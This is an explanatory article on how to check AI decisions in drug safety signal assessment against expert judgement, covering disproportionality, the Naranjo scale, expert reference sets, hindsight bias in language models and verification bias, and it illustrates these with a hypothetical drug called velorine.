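# Checking AI decisions against expert judgement in drug safety signal assessment

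## Drug safety signals and the decisions AI now makes about them

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, mostly after they are on the market. Trials before approval usually involve too few patients, over too short a time, to reveal rare harms. Regulators and companies therefore collect reports of suspected reactions for as long as a medicine is on sale. Specialists read the reports, decide which point to a possible new risk, and recommend what to do about it.

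According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the European Union's database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025 and held more than 31 million by the end of the year. Software has helped sort such collections since the late 1990s, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose or make some of the decisions that specialists used to make alone. One way to check these systems is to compare their decisions with those of experts on the same material.

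### From a patient's report to a change in the label

Velorine is a hypothetical medicine that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. A 54-year-old man starts taking it and three weeks later is in hospital with acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. His doctor suspects the tablets and reports the case.

The result is a case report, formally called an individual case safety report, which describes a suspected harm in one patient. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, say a company must submit a report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once it has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a reaction and a suspect product. Staff at the company or the national authority check for these, decide whether the event is serious and whether the label already mentions it, and write back to the reporter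 for missing details. Much of the useful clinical information is in a free-text narrative rather than the coded fields. In the velorine case, the doctor gives dates and a blood test but does not mention alcohol or gallstones (both common causes of pancreatitis) or what happened after the patient stopped the tablets. The same patient may also enter the database twice, once through the hospital and once through the company. The European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025.

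Once in the database, the report counts towards a drug-event pair, in this case velorine with pancreatitis. Software regularly compares the number of reports for each pair with the number expected from the rest of the database, and raises an alert when the difference passes a threshold.

An expert then carries out signal validation, a first review to decide whether the alert merits further assessment. A signal is information that suggests a new, possibly causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that deserves investigation. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) groups the validation criteria under previous awareness of the link, strength of the evidence, and clinical relevance. For velorine, the reviewer reads the label, removes duplicates, and checks the narratives for plausible timing,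 other causes, and patients who recovered after stopping the drug and fell ill again after restarting it. Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, stress that validation should be quick and is not meant to settle whether the drug caused the event.

The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail in 2025 and had closed most of them, 894, as not validated by the end of the year. About two thirds of the 1,201 came from database screening and most of the rest from the scientific literature. The agency was monitoring 99 and still working on 175. Only 33 had gone to the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), the EU's expert committee on the safety of medicines.

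Suppose velorine is one of the few. Within 30 days, a PRAC member responsible for the medicine, or the member state that leads on it, decides whether to confirm the signal. Confirmation means that the committee should look at the signal, not that anybody has established that the medicine caused the reaction. The PRAC then sets the priority based on how severe the reaction is, how many people take the medicine and what other treatments they have. In the full assessment, the company normally has two months to submit further data, and the committee has two more to assess them, using trials, published studies and health records alongside the case reports. The PRAC may recommend a new warning, a letter to doctors, a further study or only routine monitoring. For velorine, it recommends adding pancreatitis to the product information, and the company applies for the change.

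In 2025 the PRAC handled 60 confirmed signals, 27 of which came from member states. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to a recommended label update and 12 to routine monitoring, while 21 were still under evaluation.

Companies have their own signal processes. In an EU pilot that began in 2018, they also had to notify regulators of certain signals they found in EudraVigilance. Regulators received 61 notifications, considered 13 valid and eventually confirmed one. Companies sent clearer cases by other routes, such as an application to change the label, so these figures are not an error rate. The pilot ended in 2025, and the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) scheduled the matching revision of the 2017 guideline for the second quarter of 2026.

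Each step can go wrong in two directions:

| Step | Who decides | Cost of a wrong "yes" | Cost of a wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a case report | Company or authority staff | Noise that makes real signals harder to see | The harm never enters the database |
| Raising an alert | Software, within thresholds that specialists choose | Reviewers lose time they need for true signals | Detection comes late or never |
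| Validation | Expert reviewer | Months of work on a false lead | The pair drops out of view until new evidence arrives |
| Prioritisation | PRAC | A minor risk takes an urgent place | Patients remain exposed while the signal waits |
| Assessment and action | PRAC, with other EU bodies for some medicines | An unfounded warning puts patients off a useful medicine | Patients take the medicine without a warning they need |

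A wrong "no" at validation may stay hidden for years, whereas a wrong "yes" tends to be found when somebody examines the drug-event pair again at the next step.

### What an alert means

Disproportionality is a statistical finding that an event is reported with a medicine more often than the rest of the database would predict. A simple measure of it is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which an older European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* named as the measure for EudraVigilance. Suppose the database holds these reports:

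| | Pancreatitis | Other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velorine | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| All other medicines | 2,000 | 398,000 | 400,000 |

Pancreatitis makes up 2% of the velorine reports and 0.5% of the others:

PRR = (12 ÷ 600) ÷ (2,000 ÷ 400,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.005 = 4

Velorine had twelve reports of pancreatitis, compared with three expected at the background proportion, giving a ratio of 4. The ratio is unstable when there are few reports, so organisations often apply the threshold to the lower end of its confidence interval instead. The 95% interval here runs from about 2.3 to 7.0. If velorine had only 50 reports, one of them of pancreatitis, the ratio would still be 4, but the lower end would fall to about 0.6 and a rule requiring it to exceed 1 would raise no alert.

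The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of statistic, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). Very low thresholds give reviewers too many false alerts, and high ones delay or prevent the detection of real reactions.

A ratio of 4 does not mean that velorine quadruples the risk of pancreatitis, because the table counts reports, not patients, and does not show how many people took the medicine without trouble. The ratios do correlate with the relative risks found in epidemiological studies, but other factors can raise them. Very high triglycerides can cause pancreatitis, so people who need velorine would get it more often even if the drug were harmless. Publicity about a suspected harm prompts more people to report it. Duplicate reports also inflate the count. If five of the twelve reports repeat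 earlier ones, removing them lowers the ratio to about 2.4. The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns against inferring cause or incidence from such results, which can lead to unjustified alarm. The lack of an alert also does not show that a medicine is safe.

### Causality assessment and the Naranjo scale

Causality assessment means judging how likely it is that the medicine caused the event, in one patient or across many reports. According to Ball and Dal Pan, assessments of single patients in 2022 still relied mainly on "global introspection", in which an expert considers everything in the report and gives an overall opinion.

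Naranjo and colleagues (1981) saw that assessors using the usual definitions of definite, probable, possible and doubtful reactions reached widely varying results. They replaced the assessor's overall opinion with ten questions, each with a score for "yes", "no" and "do not know". Three of these matter most for the comparisons with AI. The others include questions about earlier reports of the same reaction and what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug. Of the three, the third earns a point only for a "yes", and the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale* form scores the first two as follows:

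| Question | Yes | No | Do not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Timing: did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Alternative causes: could something else alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence: did a test or similar finding confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A total of 0 or less means doubtful, 1 to 4 possible, 5 to 8 probable, and 9 or more definite.

The man on velorine scores +2 for timing and +1 for the blood test. His high triglycerides could explain the pancreatitis, so question 5 subtracts a point. The remaining questions add nothing, and his total is 2, or "possible". *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines*, a series on an eye inflammation, gives all nine cases it scores the same total, based on the same three answers. If the assessor decided that nothing else could explain the man's pancreatitis, question 5 would give +2 and his total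 would be 5, or "probable". So two assessors who differ only on question 5 can put the same patient in different categories.

An answer of "do not know" always scores 0, so a report with plausible timing and nothing else is rated "possible", just as a full report with mixed evidence is. The review *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* notes that the scale also rates one drug at a time, ignores interactions between drugs, and has not been confirmed as valid and reliable in children.

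Judging whether a drug can cause an event is a different task from judging whether it did so in one patient. A dozen cases rated "possible" do not establish a causal link by themselves. Norén and colleagues note that people assessing a whole signal broadly follow nine viewpoints proposed by the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, such as the consistency of the evidence and its biological plausibility.

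### Where AI enters

People in pharmacovigilance use the term AI broadly. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, Niklas Norén says he would not call disproportionality AI in itself, but counts it as a simple form of AI once an organisation uses it to direct reviewers to particular cases. The centre works with VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. The centre's predictive model, vigiRank, also considers where reports come from and how good they are. Language-processing tools extract facts from narratives and labels. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can attempt tasks without specific training. Norén is concerned that this makes tools much cheaper to build, although they need at least as much checking as before.

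AI can be used at several points in the assessment of velorine. It can sort incoming case reports so that people read the important ones first, and it can rank the alerts. It can propose a validation category, such as "validate", "monitor" or "close". It can answer the Naranjo questions or estimate causality another way, and it can draft the written assessment.

Only some of this is routine. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings regulators, companies and academics together to write guidance, published a list of deployed systems in December 2025. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) includes the following:

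- coding of medicine names and detection of duplicates;
- triage of case reports, at the Swedish Medical Products Agency and at pharmaceutical companies;
- alert triage at various authorities and companies, and predictive models for VigiBase and at Lareb, the Dutch pharmacovigilance centre;
- grouping of similar reports, and searches of the literature for safety data.

The same work describes support for validation decisions as a research effort, and using language models to summarise narratives or draft letters to reporters as early applications. The list is probably incomplete, since companies often buy their systems from vendors who publish little about them. At the European Medicines Agency, automatic case adjudication and literature review were still pilots in the March 2026 report. On the public record, AI in routine use mostly determines what experts look at, and systems that assess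 validity or cause are largely experimental.

Whether a system advises or decides depends on how people use it. In what CIOMS calls a "human-in-the-loop" system, a person and a machine reach the decision by interacting. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, the machine produces the result and a person checks it. Published guidance recommends more oversight as the machine acts more on its own. In practice, the line between advising and deciding can be unclear. If a model ranks the pair velorine and pancreatitis 900th in a list and reviewers have time for only 300 pairs, nobody will review that pair, even though the model has officially only advised them.

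Advice also changes what people do. Norén describes duplicate detection in which simple rules flagged almost every true duplicate, but also many false ones. The reviewers became so used to false alarms that they missed real duplicates, so reviewers and software together performed worse than the software's own figures suggested. Evaluating an advisory system therefore requires checking the decisions people make with its help, as well as comparing its output with expert decisions.

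### Cross-validation, reliability and validity

Cross-validation here means comparing AI decisions with expert decisions on the same material. For example, a team might ask experts to classify 300 drug-event pairs without seeing the AI's answers, run the AI on the same pairs, and examine where the two differ.

In machine learning, validation can mean cross-validation, in which developers split a dataset into, say, five parts, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served once as the test. This estimates how well the model predicts the labels in that dataset. If the labels reflect one company's habits, a model can predict them very well and still disagree with independent experts.

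Assessments are reliable if they are consistent, as when a system treats the same pair the same way twice or two reviewers reach the same verdict, and valid if they are correct. A program that closed every pair would be perfectly reliable but useless, even though it would agree with the experts most of the time. By the end of 2025, the European Medicines Agency had closed, put under monitoring or sent to the PRAC 1,026 potential signals from that year, and 87% of these had been closed.

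Validity is harder to establish because the correct answer may not be available. Experts often disagree, and their conclusions are provisional. When the European Medicines Agency calls a signal refuted, it means assessors could not establish a causal link at that point. An AI that flags velorine after experts have closed the signal may be wrong or may have found a real risk early, and it can take years of further reports or a large study to tell which.

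## Building the expert reference

The expert reference is the set of human decisions that a team compares with the AI's decisions. The team can ask experts for new decisions, take old ones from its files, or wait for regulators' conclusions. Faults in the reference can look like faults in the AI. For example, if the experts read full narratives while the AI receives only coded fields, the AI may score badly because it lacked information. Good references are scarce. Coste (2022), in *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, reviewed studies of routinely collected health data and named the lack of a gold-standard reference set as one reason their performance results were hard to replicate.

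### The question, the unit and the answers

"Is velorine with pancreatitis a signal?" is too vague for comparing the AI's answers with the experts'. One assessor may take it to mean "does velorine cause pancreatitis?" and another "is this worth a full assessment?". A reviewer can answer no to the first and yes to the second, because signal validation does not establish whether the drug caused the event. The team should write one question that matches the decision the system will support, and give it to the experts and the AI in the same words. For signal validation, the question could be "On the evidence available on this date, should this drug-event pair go forward to full assessment?"

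The experts and the AI also need to judge the same unit, which may be one man's case report or all twelve reports of velorine with pancreatitis. A signal can also cover several event terms, because MedDRA, the standard dictionary for coding events, has separate terms for closely related problems. Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014), in *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, merged such terms when they built a reference set from US label changes. They treated QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical cycle, and the dangerous arrhythmia it can lead to as one event. If experts judge the merged event and the AI judges each term, one expert decision will be compared with several AI decisions.

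The answer categories should be the ones reviewers use at work, such as "validate", "monitor" and "close", plus "cannot tell". Assessors often use "cannot tell" when it is available. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset for Assessing the Performance* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier reference sets, including one on medicines for children. Its developers reviewed 256 pairs, accepted 37 as true reactions and 90 as negatives, and could not classify the other half. In a similar set for childhood vaccines, 51 of 182 pairs were left unclassified. Without a "cannot tell" option, assessors would have had to guess the answers for these pairs.

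The line between two categories can depend on how the labels will be used. In an example from CIOMS, an organisation may label pairs of reports as suspected duplicates quite freely if a person will check each pair, but more cautiously if software will remove duplicates automatically. A reference built for one of these uses would mark correct decisions as errors in the other.

### What each side sees

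The simplest rule is to give the experts and the AI the same file, frozen on the same date. It would hold the case reports with their narratives, the current label, the disproportionality result and any relevant literature. It should not include the AI's answer or its ranking of the drug-event pair, because reviewers who have seen these may follow them.

An expert limited to a fixed file may decide less well than usual, because in normal work they can search the literature, ask a colleague or write back to the reporter. A team could instead let the expert and the AI each work with everything they normally have. That comparison is closer to daily practice, but if the two disagree, it is harder to tell whether they judged the evidence differently or had different evidence.

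### The assessors and their guide

With only one assessor, nobody can tell whether a disagreement with the AI is an AI error or a result of that person's habits. CIOMS advises having several people judge the same material, or at least part of it, to reduce inconsistency. It also accepts that this limits the size of the reference set, since a team with a fixed budget can have 300 pairs judged twice or 600 judged once. One compromise is to have every pair judged once and a random subset judged again by a second assessor.

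The assessors should be people who make this kind of decision for a living. A physician with years of experience in signal validation and a recent recruit who codes incoming reports may read the same file very differently, so anyone publishing the results should say whose judgement served as the reference. CIOMS asks organisations to disclose the assessors' qualifications, any parallel judgements and how well these agreed.

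According to its report, it is also preferable for assessors to be blinded to the specific AI model, to avoid conflicts of interest and confirmation bias. This means hiding more than the model's answers. An assessor who helped build the system may want it to do well, and one who knows that it favours pairs with many reports may start to give report counts more or less weight.

For new references, CIOMS recommends a written annotation guide, which defines each category and settles recurring difficulties in advance. A guide for velorine's file might include these rules:

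- If the label already lists the event, choose "close", unless the reports suggest that it is more severe or more frequent than the label describes.
- Count the treated disease as a possible alternative cause, but do not close a pair for that reason alone.
- Choose "monitor" if the evidence is weak but further reports could change the answer, and "cannot tell" if the file lacks the facts needed to choose.

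Assessors should try the guide on pairs outside the comparison, so that the team can rewrite any rule that assessors interpret differently. CIOMS points out that this work can be useful in itself, because it exposes decision rules that had been implicit and had varied within the organisation. But detailed rules can also lead assessors to agree on wrong answers, as would happen if the second rule above were wrong. The team should give the AI the same guide where possible. A language model can take it as part of its instructions, but a model trained on old decisions has already learned whatever rules applied then.

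### From several answers to one

The team should decide how to settle disagreements between assessors before anybody sees the results. A majority vote among three people is quick and easy to explain, but it ignores their reasons, and with four categories to choose from, there may be no majority. At a consensus meeting, somebody can point out a fact the others missed, but a confident or senior colleague may also persuade them to change their answers. Senior review takes less time than a meeting, but one person then decides all the hardest pairs.

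Whichever method the team chooses, it should keep the experts' original answers. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a project on writing up rare disease cases, is an example from outside drug safety. At least two experts independently reviewed each of 632 candidate cases, and the project team kept their judgements and measured agreement before disagreements were settled by adjudication. The reviewers removed cases that failed their checks instead of correcting them.

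Contested drug-event pairs should stay in the reference set, because without them it would be easier to assess than real cases. *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* (Noren, Meldau and Ellenius, 2025) lists a lack of difficult positive cases among the pitfalls that make a system look better than it is.

### Fresh judgements, old files and later outcomes

| Reference | Main strengths | Main faults |
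|---|---|---|
| Fresh blinded judgements | The team controls the question, the file and the guide | Expensive, so usually small; experts can share a mistake |
| Past decisions from company files | Plentiful and cheap; made under real conditions | Old criteria, one company's habits, often a single reviewer |
| Later outcomes, such as label changes | Based on more evidence than the first reviewer had | Slow; a missing label entry does not show that a drug is harmless |

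Teams need to clean past decisions before using them as a reference. CIOMS advises them to clarify what each category meant, check that every old decision fits the definition, and leave out decisions that followed outdated principles or relied on different kinds of data. Suppose a company introduced the category "monitor" in 2021. Before then, its reviewers put drug-event pairs they wanted to monitor under "close", so a "close" from 2019 could mean either "close" or "monitor" today. If the reviewer wrote down a reason, the team can reclassify the decision. Otherwise, the team should drop it.

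A model that learned from these files must not be tested on the same decisions. CIOMS wants test data to be independent of everything used in development, and all design choices to be fixed before the developers first open the test set. It also warns of subtler overlap, such as when the training and test sets cover the same few drugs but the system will have to handle many more. An earlier AI tool may also have contributed to the decisions in recent files. If nobody recorded this, a new model could be compared partly with that tool rather than with experts.

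Later outcomes come closest to an independent check, but they are not proof either. Harpaz and colleagues explain that an event can go on a US label when there is reasonable evidence of a causal link, even if nobody has definitively established one. Negatives are even harder to establish. *Standard-based comprehensive detection of adverse drug reaction signals from nursing statements* took its positives from SIDER 2, a database of side effects extracted from package inserts. SIDER 2 lists 103,156 drug-event pairs, about 3% of the possible combinations of its drugs and events. Some of the other 97% may be real reactions that nobody has found yet.

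A later outcome is also a poor measure of how well the reviewer judged the evidence available at the time. A reviewer who closed the signal for velorine and pancreatitis on the basis of three poor reports may have made a sound decision, even if the label changed four years later. Fresh judgements are better for testing whether the AI handles the available evidence as experts do, and later outcomes for testing whether it finds real risks early.

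### Hindsight in experts and in language models

Teams that cannot wait for outcomes often test a system on historical data. They pick a signal that regulators have since confirmed, remove all data from after a chosen date, and check whether the system would have found the signal. This works for a statistical method that only counts reports, but Norén, Caster and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Zoo or Savannah?* that such tests are unsuitable for manual or partly manual methods, because experienced safety scientists already know which historical signals turned out to be true. CIOMS raises the same problem for tests of experts and AI working together.

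A language model can also have the advantage of hindsight. Its training text may include the revised label, the regulator's announcement and years of articles about the reaction, and cutting the case file off at an earlier date does not remove that information from the model. Hiding the drug's name may not help, since the drug class, the event and the dates can be enough to identify a famous case. Buyers of commercial models usually cannot inspect the training data to check whether it covers a case.

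To reduce the risk that the model already knows the outcomes, the team can test it only on pairs whose outcome became public after its training data ended, with web search switched off. The team can also ask the model what it knows about each pair, without giving it the file, and exclude any pair for which it can describe the later decision. Using recent pairs is the stronger safeguard, because a decision may still have influenced a model that fails to recall it.

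### Why emerging signals make a better test

Long-known reactions are much easier to detect than new ones, which limits their value as test material even though there are thousands of them and few people dispute them. Norén and colleagues illustrate this with narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in children and adolescents who had received the pandemic influenza vaccine Pandemrix. On 17 August 2010, when the public first heard of the signal, VigiBase held three such reports, all from Sweden. By June 2014, it held 752 from 12 countries. Almost any method would find the link in the 2014 data, but only a fairly sensitive method would find it in the 2010 data.

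The choice can change which method appears better. The same researchers compared a disproportionality measure with a simple count of reports, scoring both by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true reaction above a randomly chosen negative pair, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Reference set | True reactions | AUC, disproportionality | AUC, report count |
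|---|---|---|---|
| Established reactions on EU labels, data from 2013 | 16,811 | 0.622 | 0.739 |
| Historical EU signals, data cut off in 2004 | 264 | 0.736 | 0.707 |

The simple count clearly outperformed disproportionality analysis on the established reactions, and a regulator relying on that result might have abandoned the analysis. On the emerging signals, disproportionality analysis did better, though by a smaller margin. Established reactions have had years to accumulate reports, helped by publicity.

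Health records also change once a risk is known. In British records, patients about to start naproxen, a painkiller that can cause stomach bleeding, had unusually few recent bleeds, probably because doctors avoided giving it to those who had bled. Abnormal liver tests clustered on the day patients first received simvastatin, a cholesterol drug with a known liver risk, probably because of extra testing. An AI could learn to recognise patterns that arise because doctors already know the risk, and then fail on a new drug nobody yet suspects. CIOMS likewise considers historical signals a more relevant test of signal detection than well-known reactions on the label.

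### Time-indexed reference sets

To test a system on emerging signals, a team needs the date when each reaction became known. A time-indexed reference set records this date for every drug-event pair, so the team can hide all later data from the system.

Harpaz and colleagues used label changes that the FDA announced in 2013 to build the first set designed for this purpose. They began with 975 changes and applied ten rules to remove unsuitable ones, such as those for events that an earlier label had mentioned or that had first appeared in trials before approval. This left 91 changes, which gave 62 positive pairs after related events were merged. For negatives, they combined the same drugs and events at random and kept 75 pairs that did not appear on the labels. At least two of the researchers carried out each step independently.

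They then tested the FDA's main statistical method on the agency's own reports. The AUC was 0.81 with data up to the third quarter of 2013, 0.77 with data up to the end of 2011, and 0.70 with data up to the end of 2007. Earlier detection was harder, which they could not have measured using a reference set without dates.

The set by Kefala and colleagues, released in March 2026, is far larger. It uses the Summary of Product Characteristics, the official EU prescribing document, of every medicine authorised centrally for the whole EU. The European Commission keeps the old versions, so one can look up when a reaction first appeared. The researchers built the set in four steps:

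1. They downloaded 17,763 versions of the documents for 1,513 medicines, dating from 1995 to December 2025.
2. They extracted the section on undesirable effects from each, and the language model DeepSeek V3 listed the events in it.
3. They matched these events to MedDRA terms, 73.5% by identical wording and another 22.2% with the model's help.
4. They recorded when each event entered the document, along with the type of regulatory procedure and, where available, the date of the relevant PRAC meeting.

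Two researchers then compared the extracted events with the latest version of every document. The model's accuracy was 95.1%, and its most common error was missing events, which the researchers added by hand.

The finished set covers 1,479 medicines still on the market and holds 110,823 drug-event pairs. Of these, 82,534 were in the documents from the start and are of little use for testing early detection. The other 28,289 were added after approval. If pancreatitis had been added to a medicine's label in June 2019, for example, a team could give its system the reports up to June 2017 and see whether it flags the pair. The team could then repeat the test with later cut-offs to find out how much warning the system would have given.

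The set has several limits for this use:

- **The dates are late.** They mark the end of the procedure that changed the label, and regulators may have started work months earlier. For the US set, Harpaz and colleagues put the gap at up to two years. A cut-off just before the label date would include reports that people sent in because the signal was already public.
- **Some dates may be wrong.** The manual check covered only the latest documents. If the model missed an event in a 2012 version and found it in the 2015 version, the recorded date would be three years late.
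- **Not every addition is a new discovery.** Harpaz and colleagues discarded more than 90% of the label changes they started with. The 28,289 additions would need similar filtering before a team could treat them all as emerging signals.
- **It contains only positives.** The set can test whether a system finds real reactions, but not whether it is right to close a pair. A team would have to add its own negatives.
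- **Coverage is uneven.** Medicines authorised in single countries are missing, and cancer and immune-system drugs account for 45,692 of the pairs.

Language models also need a check for prior exposure, because the documents are public and a model trained on text from 2026 could have read every label in the set. A team can use the dates to select only additions made after a model's training ended, but for the newest models there may be none until somebody extends the set. The researchers have published their code, which makes extending it easier.

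### A specimen protocol for 300 drug-event pairs

The protocol below uses new judgements on current alerts, so neither the experts nor the AI can have access to the pairs' outcomes. The dates and working times are illustrative.

1. **Question.** "On the evidence available on 30 September 2026, should this pair go forward to full assessment?" The answers are "validate", "monitor", "close" and "cannot tell".
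2. **Pairs.** The team selects 300 alerts on which no regulator or company has announced a decision by the cut-off date.
3. **File.** Each file contains the reports with duplicates removed, the label, the disproportionality result and a literature search, all as of 30 September. Both sides receive the same file and the same guide, and neither may search the web.
4. **Assessors.** Two experienced signal reviewers judge all 300 pairs separately, in different random orders. Neither worked on the system or knows which model is under test. At 20 minutes a pair, their 600 judgements take 200 hours.
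5. **Trial run.** The assessors first try the guide on 30 other pairs, and the team revises any unclear rules.
6. **AI run.** The team fixes the model version, instructions and settings before anyone opens the experts' answers.
7. **Reasons.** Each assessor records a reason for every answer, the evidence that counted most, and whether the pair was already familiar. The AI completes the same form and cites the passages it relied on. CIOMS cautions that a language model's explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact, so the cited passages are more useful than the explanation.
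8. **Final answer.** If the two assessors agree, their answer stands. If not, a senior reviewer decides after reading both reasons but without seeing the AI's answer. The team keeps all the original answers.
9. **Follow-up.** In September 2028 the team looks up what regulators have decided about each pair, which gives it a second reference based on later outcomes.

For velorine with pancreatitis, the two assessors' forms might look like this:

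| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Validate | Monitor |
| Reason | Twelve reports against three expected, most within a month of the first dose | High triglycerides could explain most of the cases |
| Evidence that counted most | One patient recovered after stopping and fell ill again after restarting | No report gives triglyceride levels at the time of the event |
| Already familiar with the pair? | No | No |

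The senior reviewer can now go straight to the patient who restarted the drug and check whether high triglycerides could explain that case too.

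## Choosing which decisions to check

The 300 alerts in the specimen protocol would contain few true signals, meaning pairs that the experts would send to full assessment. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency sent 33 of 1,201 potential signals (2.7%) to the PRAC. At that rate, about 8 of the 300 alerts would be true signals. If the AI flagged six of the eight, its recall would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 97%. After 200 hours of expert work, the team still would not know whether the AI misses most of the true signals or almost none.

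A team can learn more from the same hours of expert review by deliberately choosing which drug-event pairs to check, but some ways of choosing them make the AI look much better than it is.

### Why true signals are rare

A large database covers thousands of medicines and thousands of event terms, so there are millions of possible medicine-event pairs. CIOMS points out that most of these pairs are not adverse reactions. Recently detected signals are even rarer than adverse reactions. Duplicate reports are an extreme example of rarity. If 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a single duplicate, the chance that two randomly chosen reports are duplicates is 1 in 10 million.

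Suppose an AI screens 10,000 drug-event pairs, of which 100 are true signals:

| | True signals | Not signals | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,680 | 9,700 |
| All pairs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The AI's precision, the share of its flags that are true signals, is 80 out of 300, or 27%. Its recall, the share of true signals that it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 97.6%, but a program that closed every pair would reach 99% because only 1% of pairs are true signals. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement but is also sensitive to this imbalance.

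### What a review of the flags leaves out

The check that adds the least work is to have experts review the 300 flagged pairs, which somebody has to read anyway. They would find 80 true signals and correctly put the precision at 27%. But this review can't measure recall, because it doesn't show how many true signals the AI missed. With the same 80 found, recall would be 100% if the AI had missed none and 29% if it had missed 200.

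Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when the result of the test under study determines who gets the reference test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer. According to the review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, leaving unverified people out of the calculation makes sensitivity (recall) look too high and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears) look too low. In the example of the 10,000 pairs, a team that calculated recall from the reviewed pairs alone would get 80 out of 80.

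A related bias arises when positive and negative results get different reference tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using the better test for the positives can inflate both sensitivity and specificity. A drug safety team could easily make this mistake if experts read the flagged pairs but an unflagged pair counts as "not a signal" when the label does not list the event. New signals are usually missing from the label, so most of the AI's misses would count as correct decisions.

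### How much a clean sample proves

To estimate recall, the team has to send the same experts some pairs that the AI did not flag, with the same kind of file as the flagged pairs. It should mix the two groups so that the experts cannot guess what the AI decided.

Suppose the team draws 500 of the 9,700 unflagged pairs at random. Each of the 20 missed signals has a 5.2% chance of being in the sample and a 94.8% chance of being left out. The chance that all 20 are left out is 0.948 to the 20th power, or about 35%. In roughly one in three such samples, the team would find no misses and might conclude that there were none.

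The rule of three shows how many misses a clean sample still allows. If a share *p* of the unflagged pairs are true signals, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*, which is the upper 95% limit. Here:

3 ÷ 500 = 0.6%, and 0.6% of 9,700 = 58 possible misses

Recall could therefore be as low as 80 ÷ (80 + 58), or 58%. If one miss were found, the best estimate would be 19 misses and a recall of 80%, which is almost exactly right, but the 95% interval for recall would still run from 43% to 99%.

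Statistical corrections for verification bias do not make up for a small sample. They estimate the missing results from the people whose results doctors did verify, and they were inadequate in the simulation study that used the PSA example when there were few false negatives. A good signal detection system also produces few false negatives.

A team can check a much larger sample if software does the first reading. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a project outside drug safety, searched police crash reports for pregnant people, using a list of terms as a first filter. To find out what the filter missed, the researchers screened 499,306 random reports that it had not picked out. They adjudicated 42 of the 45 resulting candidates and confirmed 14 as real misses, which implied about 148 missed cases in all and a recall of 97.3% for the filter. A drug safety team could do the same with a second,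 independent model, but this would not find signals that both systems overlook, so the estimated recall is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Enriched test sets

A team can avoid the shortage of signals by enriching the test set, which means including more signals in it, for example 500 known signals and 500 other pairs. This gives a far more stable estimate of recall. The hypothetical AI would flag 400 of the 500 signals. It wrongly flags 2.2% of non-signals (220 out of 9,900), so it would also flag about 11 of the other 500 pairs. Its precision would be 400 out of 411, or 97%, compared with 27% before, even though the system is the same.

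*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula. With *p* for the share of true signals, TPR for recall and FPR for the share of non-signals that the system wrongly flags:

Precision = (*p* × TPR) ÷ (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

With recall at 80% and false flags at 2.2%, precision depends on the share of signals as follows:

| True signals among the pairs | Precision |
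|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 1% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

Enrichment is common in signal detection research. The vigiRank study used 264 past signals and 5,280 negative pairs, so about 5% of its pairs were signals. This is fine as long as nobody presents the precision on such a set as the precision users will see. A team that knows the real share of signals can put it into the formula to get a more realistic figure.

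However, the formula cannot correct recall if the added signals are unusually easy. CIOMS warns that this happens when developers use a rule of thumb to find extra positives, because the rule tends to miss the same cases that are difficult for the AI. If a team collects signals by searching for pairs with a high proportional reporting ratio, it will have few signals with only three or four reports, where an AI would help most.

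Ranking measures such as the AUC can also hide the problem, because they do not change with the share of signals. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the gullet, using a large test set in which they were about as rare as in practice. Several teams had strong ranking scores, but at the settings needed for high recall, precision was below 4% for every team.

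### Test sets for rare events: three case studies

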